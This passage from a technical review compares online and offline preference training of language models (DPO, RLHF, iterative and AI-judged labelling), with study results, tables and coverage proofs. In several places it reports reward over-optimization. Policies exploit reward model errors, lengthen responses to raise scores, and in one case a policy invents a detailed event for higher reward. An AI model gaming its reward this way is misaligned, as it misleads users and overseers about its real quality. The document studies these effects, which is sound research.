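Experiments with real text show that over-optimization can start early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third direct method. With a weak penalty, most runs performed best after a quarter of the data, and further training on new pairs made them worse. The smallest model over-optimized almost at once, while the largest showed little or no over-optimization with IPO. As in Tang and colleagues' experiments, a policy's accuracy at ordering pairs barely predicted how well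 it wrote, among models of the same size.

### Responses from a stronger model

Few developers still treat offline and online training as alternatives. Zhao and colleagues describe current post-training as a series of stages that combine outside data with the model's own responses. Developers now have to decide which responses to use and when to replace them.

A policy's own responses suit its training but can't be much better than what it already writes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, tested whether responses from a much stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, would be more useful. A reward model chose the best and worst of several responses to each prompt, and DPO trained the policy on these pairs. For a Mistral model with little training beyond supervised fine-tuning, the stronger model's responses gave clearly better results. For two models that had already been through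 full post-training, the policy's own responses were better:

| Source of responses | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma-2-9B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 46.9 | 35.1 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Starting policy | 48.1 | 35.2 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| First few tokens from the stronger model, the rest from the starting policy | 50.6 | 37.9 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

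The policy's own responses have a small advantage for Llama and a moderate one for Gemma. The choice of outside model can matter more. When Athene-70B wrote the responses, Gemma's AlpacaEval score was only 57.2. For a smaller, 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the stronger model's responses and the policy's own were about equally good.

The mixed responses did best. The stronger model wrote the first two to eight tokens (words or parts of words), and the policy wrote the rest. For Gemma, this raised the average reward from 0.147 to 0.150, close to the stronger model's 0.151. The mixed responses scored 0.90 on the researchers' measure of how natural a text is for the policy, compared with 0.91 for the policy's own responses and 0.54 for the stronger model's. The researchers tried three prefix lengths and kept the best, so the results may slightly overstate the method's benefit.

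A higher reward doesn't always mean a better answer, though. In one case, the policy declined a request to describe a specific event. When given the opening words "A few years ago", it described one in detail and received a higher reward. A reward model that receives only the text can't determine whether the event happened.

### Offline training of research agents

The case for offline training is strongest where fresh responses are expensive. A research agent may run a dozen web searches to answer one question, and online training repeats this thousands of times. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 50 steps of online reinforcement learning cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

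OffSeeker, an 8-billion-parameter research agent, was trained without any online reinforcement learning. It first learned to imitate 33,000 records of stronger models doing research. It then made several attempts at each task in a set, an AI judge scored the attempts, and one round of DPO trained it on 21,000 pairs of better and worse attempts. That round raised its score on each of six benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.9 points. On BrowseComp-ZH, a test of difficult web searches in Chinese, OffSeeker scored 26.6, while WebSailor-32B, an agent four times its size that was trained partly online, scored 25.5.

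This result shows that offline training can produce a competitive agent, but Zhou and colleagues did not train a full online version of OffSeeker for comparison. WebExplorer, an agent of the same size trained partly online, scored 31.8 on BrowseComp-ZH. It beat OffSeeker on three of the six benchmarks and lost on the other three. The two agents also learned from different data.

Scores for the same agent before and after online training are more informative, but they are mixed. On BrowseComp-ZH, online training raised WebSailor-v2's score from 28.3 to 44.1, while DeepDive-9B's score fell from 15.7 to 15.1. OffSeeker's data are also arguably not fully offline, because the agent itself wrote both attempts in every DPO pair. The data were therefore fresh when DPO began, and Tang and colleagues' results support using fresh data.

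### How often to refresh the responses

Responses can be generated all at once, at every training step, or on many schedules in between. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several of these schedules with DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used one copy of the model to generate responses while they trained another, and copied the trained weights to the first after every $s$ updates. With $s=1$, training is fully online. In the offline condition, the starting model generated every response.

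An 8-billion-parameter reward model ranked the responses to chat prompts, and a program checked the answers to maths problems. Every schedule used the same scoring, so the DPO runs differ mainly in how fresh the responses were. The table also includes GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GPT-4o judged the responses on the two chat benchmarks.

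| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | Unstable | Unstable |
| DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 updates | Not tested | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refresh every update | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, refresh every update | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

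On maths, refreshing the responses every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them at every update. On AlpacaEval, refreshing every 10 updates gave 93% of the gain from offline to fully online training, and refreshing every 5 gave 82%, a difference small enough to be noise. The policy trained with a refresh every 10 updates scored a weak 43.0 on Arena-Hard, but when an older version of GPT-4 judged the same benchmark, it scored 59.4, against 60.1 for the fully online policy.

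For chat training against a learned reward model, the best available estimate is therefore that generating fresh responses every 5 to 10 updates brings most of the benefit. This estimate comes from one base model and one reward model, and the number of updates is only a rough guide. How far the policy has moved since it generated the responses probably matters more. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, so 100 updates went through all of them three times. They also used a lower KL coefficient than DPO on maths (0.01 compared with 0.1), which let the policy move faster.

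Reinforcement learning can tolerate older responses if the update corrects for their age. The usual correction compares a token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote it. With $\rho$ as the ratio of the two and $A$ as the amount by which the response beat the group average, training maximizes

$$\min\big\{\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big\}$$

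where the clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, training stops reinforcing a token in a good response once the token is 20% more likely than it was at the time of writing.

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained with this correction on responses up to 32 updates old showed no measurable loss of accuracy on school maths problems. Without clipping, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 6.3 points. But in *GAC* (2026), standard GRPO lost accuracy when responses were 16 updates old and collapsed at 32. The first study's responses ranged from new to 32 updates old, so most were newer than 32 updates, which may explain part of the difference. With a further correction to the gradients, an 8-billion-parameter model in the *GAC* experiments scored 53.7% when trained on responses 16 updates old, compared with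 53.8% when trained on new ones.

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extended the refresh interval furthest, from 8 updates to 128, and accuracy stayed between 46.3% and 46.7%. All three studies used rewards that a program can check, so they measure how much old responses hurt training but can't show how a learned reward model's errors grow between refreshes.

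Lanchantin and colleagues saw such errors in their chat runs. Responses grew longer over time in both online and semi-online training because the reward model scored longer responses higher. To limit this, they adjusted the reward for length when choosing which version of each policy to keep. Fully online training on chat prompts alone also cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, even as chat scores rose. Adding maths problems with checked answers to the training raised accuracy to 57.3% and improved chat scores as well. This improvement came from a second source of judgement, the checked answers, so a more frequent refresh would not have produced it.

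## Explanations of the gap between online and offline training

Online training usually beats offline training even without a second source of judgement, such as checked answers. This is puzzling because, with fixed labels, neither the reward model nor the policy's new responses add any information about human preferences. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make this point using the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Under this theorem, processing a dataset can't increase the information it carries about its source, so training through a reward model can lose information but can't add any, compared with training on the labels directly.

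The theorem limits what a perfect learner could learn from the labels. In practice, models learn less, and explanations for the gap differ on where DPO loses more information than one-round RLHF does.

### Coverage of unlabelled responses

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, trace the gap to responses that the labelled pairs represent badly. They assume that the pairs come from the reference policy and measure coverage by how much more often another policy writes a response than the reference policy does. Global coverage means that a single constant limits this ratio for every possible policy:

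$$\max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}\quad\text{for all }\pi$$

Local coverage requires a limit, $C_\varepsilon$, only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\varepsilon$. It is weaker than global coverage, and $C_\varepsilon$ is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. In the earlier example, the reference policy writes the bad response C 0.1% of the time. A policy that always writes C has a ratio of 1,000, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is 1,000. A policy within 0.2 nats of the reference policy can write C at most about 6.3% of the time, so $C_{0.2}$ is about 63.

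Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, whereas local coverage is enough for one-round RLHF. The proof that coverage is sufficient has the same steps for both methods. Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward, explicit or implicit, $\hat\pi$ the policy that is optimal for it, and $e(y)=r^*(y)-\hat r(y)$ the error on a response whose true reward is $r^*(y)$. Since $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $\hat r$, the truly best policy $\pi^*$ can't beat it on the learned objective. Any advantage that $\pi^*$ has on the true objective $J$ must come from the errors:

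$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le \mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi^*,\,y_2\sim\hat\pi}\big[e(y_1)-e(y_2)\big]\le C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(e(y_1)-e(y_2))^2\big]}$$

The second inequality holds because the average is at most the root mean square, and replacing each of $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ by the reference policy multiplies the quantity under the root by at most $C$. The error left under the root is on the kind of pairs that labellers judged, and more labels can reduce it.

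RLHF and DPO differ in which policies $C$ has to cover. If a reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$, no policy's average score can exceed the reference policy's by more than $2R$. The RLHF optimum must score at least as well as the reference policy after the KL penalty is subtracted, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R/\beta$, and $C$ only has to cover policies within that divergence. DPO has no such limit, because its implicit reward for an unlabelled response can be any number.

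### How DPO can favour a response that nobody labelled

DPO can go wrong even when it is almost perfectly accurate on the labelled responses. Suppose the labels compare only A and B, and at $\beta=0.5$ the best policy produces A about 17% of the time and B about 83%. Suppose also that DPO's implicit rewards for A and B are both 0.05 too low. The gap between them is still exactly right, so the policy predicts the labellers' choices as well as possible. But the error multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.05/0.5}\approx 0.905$. Probabilities must sum to one, so the remaining 9.5% goes to C, which started at 0.1%. At $\beta=0.1$, the same error would give C 39%. In Song and colleagues' version, the reference policy never produces C, so giving C any probability makes the KL divergence infinite and the policy's value minus infinity.

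As with Xu and colleagues' counterexample, the contrast with RLHF is less sharp for real language models. In the example, the reward model's scores go up to 4, so the limit of $2R/\beta$ is 16 nats. A policy that always writes C is only 6.9 nats from the reference policy, so the local constant is also 1,000 and RLHF has no better guarantee than DPO. The same problem arises with longer texts. If a 100-token response has a probability of one half at each token, the reference policy writes it about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. A policy within 20 nats could still write it 30% of the time, which lowers the ratio by a factor of only about three. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local constant can be exponentially large, but assume that it isn't. Their theorem is a good account of why DPO can drift to unlabelled responses unnoticed, but it gives much less reason to think that a reward model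 will score those responses correctly.

Song and colleagues also tested this explanation with their method, HyPO, which trains on the fixed pairs with DPO's loss but adds a KL penalty measured on fresh responses. No labeller or reward model scores these responses. If DPO's only problem were weak control over how far the policy moves from the reference policy, HyPO should fix it. On summaries of Reddit posts, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The KL divergence fell from 45 to 27 nats and from 69 to 49 nats, respectively. But HyPO still did worse than PPO, so distance from the reference policy can be only part of the explanation. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalize better.

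### When the lost probability goes somewhere useful

When DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, the lost probability sometimes goes to a better response. Suppose a policy chooses among summaries of 100, 200 and 300 words, each equally likely at first, and training can change only how strongly it favours length. If each extra hundred words adds one point of reward, DPO can learn this from comparisons of the two shorter summaries alone. With $\beta=1$ and unlimited labels, the trained policy writes the shortest summary 9% of the time, the middle one 24% and the longest 67%. Both of the compared summaries have become less likely, and the probability of the best one has doubled even though it was never in a comparison.

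Song and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When rewards are a linear function of known features, the labels need to cover the features rather than every response. The same extrapolation is harmful if the rule stops holding. For example, if the 300-word summary were padded with repetition, training on labels for the two shorter summaries would still give it 67% of the probability.

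### Two routes to the same optimum

Swamy and colleagues begin with a case in which RLHF and DPO are equivalent. Suppose every available reward model has an available policy that is optimal for it, and every policy is optimal for some available reward model. RLHF finds the reward model that makes the labels most probable and then converts it into a policy. DPO searches the policies directly, treating each one as the reward model it corresponds to. With exact optimization, the two methods therefore have the same solutions, for any number of labels and any coverage. This is consistent with the result of Song and colleagues, who limit the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit rewards, so that the two methods search different sets.

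In practice, developers usually build the reward model and the policy from the same network, which comes close to the case in the theorem. Swamy and colleagues therefore started both from the same fine-tuned Pythia model, trained both on the same human labels for Reddit summaries, and used DPO's loss throughout. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o compared the results with summaries written by people. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, each averaged over three runs:

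| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Extra training steps don't explain the gap, since online DPO from the fine-tuned policy took as many steps as one pass of offline DPO. The most striking result is in the last row, where a reward model trained on the same labels DPO had already used could still improve the DPO policy.

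### Explanations that Swamy and colleagues rejected

One possibility is that the extra responses, though redundant, make optimization easier, just as filling in more squares of a Sudoku makes it quicker to solve without changing the answer. But nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate. Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data. However, a round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy when all the labelled summaries came from the fine-tuned policy.

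They also doubted that DPO's weak control over unlabelled responses explains the whole gap, because HyPO doesn't fully catch up with PPO and their own online and offline runs used the same penalty. The second argument is weaker than it looks. DPO's penalty acts only through the responses in its training pairs, and online DPO trains on responses the policy has just written, so the same penalty controls the policy better online.

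The explanation that reward models generalize better was harder to dismiss. Lin and colleagues had found that explicit reward models do better than implicit ones on unfamiliar data, and *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports the same for responses sampled from a policy. Swamy and colleagues agree, but found that explicit models also do better on held-out pairs from the training distribution. Replacing a single score for the whole summary with a sum of token log-probabilities lowered accuracy, and measuring those probabilities relative to a reference policy lowered it further. The single-score model, the most accurate of the three, was also the best at choosing among many new summaries. So whatever makes the explicit reward easier to learn within the training distribution may also explain why it generalizes better outside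 it.

### Judging as the simpler task

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a response is simpler than writing one. They compare this to a maze, where it is easier to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall than to know which way to turn at every junction.

A language model faces the junctions one token at a time. Leaving out the reference policy and setting $\beta=1$, the best policy chooses token $a$ after the text $s$ with a probability proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$, where

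$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\ \text{beginning with}\ s,a}\exp r(y)$$

The sum runs over every way of finishing the response, so $Q$ can be complicated even when $r$ is simple. A reward model only has to learn $r$, whereas DPO has to learn $Q$ directly from the labels. If networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions, a reward model will find a good simple rule first. Reinforcement learning then only has to find the best policy for that rule, so RLHF searches far fewer policies than DPO does. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the reinforcement learning step is exact, RLHF gives the same result as fitting the labels directly with the search restricted to policies that are optimal for simple reward models.

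They support the claim that judging summaries is simple by varying the reward model's size. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of up to 25 summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a larger one did no better.

They then tested tasks where the advantage should disappear. Two-word summaries require almost no planning, and on these online DPO scored 23.2%, against 21.9% for the offline DPO policy it started from. Another test used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures word overlap with a reference summary that the models couldn't see. A judge would need to know the reference text, and anyone who knew it could copy it out, so judging is no easier than writing. Online DPO scored 0.352 and offline DPO 0.354. A second offline pass reached 0.358, so there was still room to improve.

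Both predictions came true, but both results also have other possible explanations. A modest dataset can cover most plausible two-word summaries, which should remove the gap if limited coverage causes it. And a reward model without access to the reference text will predict ROUGE-L poorly, so online training would gain little from it regardless of how hard judging is compared with writing.

A clear online advantage would count against the view if it appeared on a task where judging is as hard as writing, or if it persisted with unlimited labels, which should eventually be enough to learn both how to write and how to judge. On Reddit summaries, the gap stayed about the same when the researchers reduced the number of labels. They conclude that even the full dataset is far too small to close the gap, which is possible but makes the prediction hard to test. Their view also implies a larger advantage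 on long tasks that require planning, but they didn't test this.

### When a model can't represent the right answer

The equivalence of RLHF and DPO also breaks down when one of the networks can't represent the right answer. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method wins when labels are unlimited and optimization is exact:

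| What the models can represent | Better method |
|---|---|
| Both the true reward and the best policy | Equal |
| The true reward only | RLHF is at least as good and sometimes better |
| The best policy only | DPO is at least as good and sometimes better |
| Neither, with matching limits | Equal, but online DPO can beat both |
| Neither, with different limits | Either |

Online DPO here uses the true preferences to choose between the current policy's responses, so it corresponds to training with fresh labels rather than a frozen reward model. Even with fresh labels, DPO can still fall short when only the policy is too limited.

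The three summaries show how DPO can do worse than RLHF in that case. Suppose their true rewards are 0, 1 and −2, from shortest to longest, and the policy can still only favour or avoid length. If 90% of the comparisons are between the two shorter summaries and the rest are between the two longer ones, DPO learns that length is good and writes the 300-word summary 57% of the time. With the proportions reversed, it writes that summary less than 2% of the time. RLHF with a correct reward model writes it 16% of the time in both cases, because it averages the true rewards over what the policy would write, so the result doesn't depend on how often labellers saw each pair.

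All three summaries are common in this example, so coverage is excellent. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) uses this kind of case to show that global coverage isn't enough for DPO. Song and colleagues' positive theorem still holds because it assumes that DPO has fitted the rewards accurately, but a restricted policy may not be able to fit them.

DPO and RLHF can also produce the same undesirable policy. If the reference policy writes a worse response 100 times as often as a better one, a one-point reward advantage at $\beta=0.5$ improves the better one's odds only about sevenfold, so the worse one remains much more likely. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that equivalence to RLHF does not guarantee alignment in such cases, because DPO can reduce its loss while the policy still favours the response people rejected.

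With limited labels, RLHF can outperform DPO even when the reward model and the policy could both represent the right answer. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the first token's reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With a practical fitting method, a reward model can use this sparsity to reach an error of about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ from $n$ labels. A policy choosing the first token must also account for the second token's value, which depends on all the features, so its error is at least about $d/n$. Ignoring constants, for $d=1{,}000$ and $k=5$, the reward model has the better bound up to roughly 29,000 labels. This result makes Swamy and colleagues' idea precise, although Shi and colleagues chose the task to produce the effect. In a small experiment with GPT-2 Large and 1,000 to 9,000 labels, they also found that explicit reward learning needed fewer labels than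 DPO.

### What fresh labels change

When labellers judge the policy's new responses, information about human preferences does increase, and the data-processing inequality no longer stands in the way.

Online training also improves coverage, which depends on the policy that wrote the labelled responses. A policy that always writes C has a ratio of 1,000 relative to the reference policy, but only 2.2 relative to the over-optimized policy, which writes C 46% of the time. Labels on the over-optimized policy's responses therefore limit the error on C far more tightly. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses this effect for DPO when an annotator judges a new batch from each updated policy.

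Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give one of the main guarantees for repeated labelling. In each round, their algorithm fits a reward model to all the labels so far and finds the best policy for it under the usual KL penalty. A second policy explores responses that differ from the first in ways labellers haven't yet judged. Labellers compare responses from the two, and the next round begins. Under the paper's assumptions, at least one of the policies comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value after at most about

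$$\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}\ \text{labels},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{B}+e^{-B}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward, and $B$ limits the size of the reward function's parameters. The labels arrive in roughly $d\log d$ rounds, and the algorithm needs no initial dataset with good coverage.

The argument relies on a limit on how often the algorithm can be highly uncertain. Comparing two responses reduces uncertainty about every other pair that differs in a similar way. With 100 features and standard settings, at most about 2,300 comparisons can have an uncertainty above 0.5, even if an adversary chooses them. Each round therefore either finds a policy whose rewards can already be estimated accurately from the labels or uses up some of the limited number of highly uncertain comparisons.

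Xiong and colleagues point out that the number of labels needed depends on the complexity of the reward, not of the policy. They also tested the idea on a 3-billion-parameter model, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model instead of people to label the responses. The iterated methods did better than the offline methods with the same total of 77,000 labelled pairs. The offline methods used one set of 77,000, while the iterated methods used 25,000 of those and 52,000 new ones.

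*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* presents an alternative that avoids estimating uncertainty explicitly. Like XPO, it adds an exploration bonus to DPO's loss, and its average shortfall per round shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. But the bound includes a factor of $\exp(2r_{\max}+r_{\max}/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ limits the size of the reward parameters. At $r_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ this factor is about 163,000, so the bound is uninformative until $T$ reaches tens of billions. A refinement that repeatedly changes the baseline policy removes the exponential factor, at least when the list of possible responses is fixed.

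### Assumptions that practice breaks

Xiong and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features that the reward model already has. If the model lacks a feature such as factual accuracy, training on new labels will only produce the best compromise among the other features, and that compromise may change whenever the policy changes. This is the last kind of case in Shi and colleagues' table, where neither method has a guarantee.

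The guarantee also requires labellers to follow the Bradley-Terry model with one shared reward. Pooling labels from people with different preferences breaks this assumption, even when each person follows a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose half the labellers score three responses 4, 0 and −4, and the other half are indifferent. Together they prefer the first response to the second 74% of the time, and the second to the third equally often. A Bradley-Terry model that fits both rates predicts that they will prefer the first to the third 89% of the time, but they do so only 75% of the time.

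The number of labels in the bound grows steeply with the size of the rewards, increasing almost 900-fold when $B$ rises from 1 to 5. This is because labellers almost always choose the better of two very different responses, so their choices show little about how much better it is. The algorithm must also find the exact optimum in every round and measure uncertainty precisely, and researchers can do neither for a large network. Finally, the theorem guarantees a good policy in some round, but not in any particular one. Xiong and colleagues choose the policy with a validation set, which requires a trustworthy measure of quality.

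### The explanations against the measurements

Song and colleagues' account fits the simulations in which DPO raised the probability of unlabelled responses, and HyPO's partial success supports it. But Tang and colleagues found that online training kept an advantage at equal KL divergence, so better control of that divergence can't explain that advantage. Coverage also doesn't explain why shuffling the data from an online run usually removes most of the benefit, since the shuffled data contains the same responses.

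The shuffled data are just as much of a problem for Swamy and colleagues' explanation, because the labels still came from the supposedly simpler judge. The problem is clearer in Lanchantin and colleagues' maths runs, where a program checked the answers in every condition, yet refreshing the answers during training still beat offline DPO. The ease of learning a judge can't explain that advantage, because these runs didn't require learning one.

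A better explanation distinguishes information about people's preferences from information about the reward model. Fresh responses add nothing about people's preferences, but scoring them gives the policy new information about the reward model. A fixed set of pairs reflects the reward model's scores on only a small sample of texts, and those scores become less relevant as the policy changes. Swamy and colleagues note that a developer could in principle compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling, but that would require summing over all possible texts. Sampling from the current policy is the practical way to get scores for the responses that matter next. This would explain why order matters and why a slight delay does little harm, though no theorem described here predicts how long the delay can be.

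The evidence that judging is simple also comes from policies close to the starting policy, since choosing the best of 25 summaries moves the policy only 2.3 nats. When Gao and colleagues optimized further, larger reward models let the policy move farther from its starting point before quality fell. A simple judge may therefore be good enough at the start of training and still be the first part to fail as training continues. Swamy and colleagues' account also doesn't predict the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured, as did Tang and colleagues.

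The theory is consistent with Ziegler and colleagues' finding that continued labelling mattered little for simple style tasks, where a few thousand labels may already determine the reward. It fits the results from several rounds of labelling less well. If the reward model could represent the true reward, exploitable errors should keep shrinking as labels accumulate. But Wolf and colleagues saw some over-optimization remain after four rounds, and Baldo and colleagues saw new exploits replace the ones they had corrected. Both groups used far fewer rounds and explored less carefully than the theorem requires, so their results don't contradict it. The results do suggest that its assumptions describe reward models poorly with the amount of labelling researchers can afford.

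## AI models in place of human labellers

The theory of repeated labelling assumes that someone can always compare the policy's latest responses, but few projects can pay enough people to do this. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained for up to 12,000 steps with 128 comparisons per step, or about 1.5 million labels for one run. Meta's annotators supplied more than a million for the entire *Llama 2* project. Most recent work therefore uses an AI judge, which can compare responses at every training step.

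How much such a label adds depends on what the judge has learned from, and whether it goes on learning:

| Judge | Source of its judgement | Changes during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | Human labels collected beforehand | No |
| General language model with a prompt | Its earlier training on other text, plus the instructions in the prompt | No |
| The policy itself | Whatever the policy has learned so far | Usually, along with the policy |
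| Refreshed judge | Any of these, plus evidence that arrives during training | Yes |

### Getting a label from a prompt

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes how to get preference labels from a general language model that nobody has trained for the task. The prompt starts with instructions, which can simply ask which response is better or can resemble the detailed guide that a human annotator would get. The two responses follow. The model can write out its thoughts about them before it answers "1" or "2". If it gives these two answers log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, its preference is

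$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}}$$

An AI labeller's preference can depend on which response it sees first, so Guo and colleagues ask it in both orders and average the results. A response that gets 80% when shown first and 56% when shown second ends up with 68%.

### Online AI feedback

Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2, a family of Google models. At each step, the policy, a copy of the very small PaLM 2-XS, wrote two responses to each prompt. The much larger PaLM 2-L chose between them, and the policy trained on the result immediately with DPO's loss. The offline policy learned from the human labels in existing datasets. Three human raters then scored the responses of both policies from 1 to 5 and picked the best:

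| Task | Online DPO won | Tie | Offline DPO won | Mean score, online | Mean score, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

Judging by the percentages, the samples were probably only 80 to 100 prompts per task, but the margins are too wide to be chance. Offline DPO began to over-optimize on the summaries after about 3,500 steps, but this can't explain the result because the researchers compared the best version of each policy. Replacing DPO's loss with either of two related losses gave similar results. Online training produced longer responses, which raters often favour, but its summaries also scored higher among those of the same length.

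This is rare evidence from human raters that an AI judge can improve a policy. But it doesn't isolate the effect of fresh labels, because the online policy was trained on new responses, with many more labels from a different labeller.

Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of the labeller. The researchers trained a reward model on PaLM 2-L's labels, froze it and used it to label the policy's new responses for online DPO. The resulting policy won fewer than 30% of comparisons against a policy trained on PaLM 2-L's own labels, as judged by Gemini Pro, another Google model. Both policies trained on their own responses, and both sets of labels derived from PaLM 2-L. The gap probably arose because PaLM 2-L could still label the new responses well while the reward model had to extrapolate, although a weaker reward model would have had the same effect.

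The size of the judge mattered a great deal. The table gives the online policy's win rates on Reddit summaries, again according to Gemini Pro:

| Judge | Against the starting policy | Against offline DPO | Against one-round RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS (same size as the policy) | 82% | 36% | 50% |
| PaLM 2-S | 87% | 47% | 64% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95% | 82% | 87% |

When the judge was the same size as the policy, online training had no advantage over offline DPO. Human raters also found no advantage, scoring the online policy 3.41 and the offline policy 3.46. Fresh responses and unlimited labels were therefore not enough to beat old human labels on this task, and much of the gain in the main experiment must have come from the larger model's judgement. On the helpfulness task, however, a PaLM 2-S policy with the smaller PaLM 2-XS as judge still won 59% of comparisons with offline DPO.

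### A fixed reward model in place of people

Dong and colleagues tried a cheaper alternative, a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on a broad mixture of open preference datasets. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts. The reward model picked the best and worst response to each prompt, and DPO then trained the policy on all the pairs collected so far. Each round continued from the last policy but kept the original policy as the reference for the KL penalty. This halved the training time with no visible loss of quality.

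They then repeated the procedure with a penalty on length, which took one point off the score per thousand characters, and with an older reward model called UltraRM-13B. The AlpacaEval 2 scores below are adjusted for length:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | Not reported |
| Three rounds, new reward model | 31.3 | 29.1 | 100% |
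| Three rounds, new reward model with length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 58% |
| Three rounds, UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 114% |

Three rounds of training with the new reward model clearly beat ordinary DPO, but the same procedure with UltraRM-13B did slightly worse than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2. UltraRM-13B was more biased towards long responses. Among responses to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with length, compared with 0.06 for the new reward model. Although both correlations are small, the policies wrote much longer responses than the starting model. Dong and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds amplify the bias.

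The length penalty also had opposite effects on the two benchmarks, raising one score by 7 points and lowering the other by 7. Both benchmarks use AI judges, so their scores can't establish which policy people would prefer. One of Dong and colleagues' policies scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, but its results on academic tests had dropped sharply. They released a different version, which they chose by having people look at its answers to randomly selected prompts.

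The comparison with ordinary DPO is also weak evidence about the effect of iteration itself, because the reward model was trained on a wide range of human labels. An iterative method with access to more preference data than the offline method should perform better.

### The same data for both methods

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, which Zhang, Zhou and Cai published in September 2026, removes that advantage. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled one set of conversations, and every method learned from those labels alone. The policy had 2.8 billion parameters. For iterative DPO, the researchers trained a separate reward model of the same size on the labels, froze it, and used it over three rounds to pick the best and worst of eight new responses per prompt.

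They also tested a way of using the reward model without any new responses. Suppose it gives the preferred response in an old pair a probability of $\hat p$. Instead of treating the label as certain, the policy trains towards

$$t=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p,\qquad \mathcal L=-\,t\log p_\theta-(1-t)\log(1-p_\theta)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability implied by the policy's implicit reward and $\alpha$ controls how much the original label counts. At $\alpha=1$ this is ordinary DPO. At $\alpha=0$, a pair that the reward model considers a 60–40 call pulls the policy towards 60%. The researchers call this preference distillation. The win rates average two comparisons judged by the gold model, one with the starting policy's responses and one with the preferred responses in the dataset:

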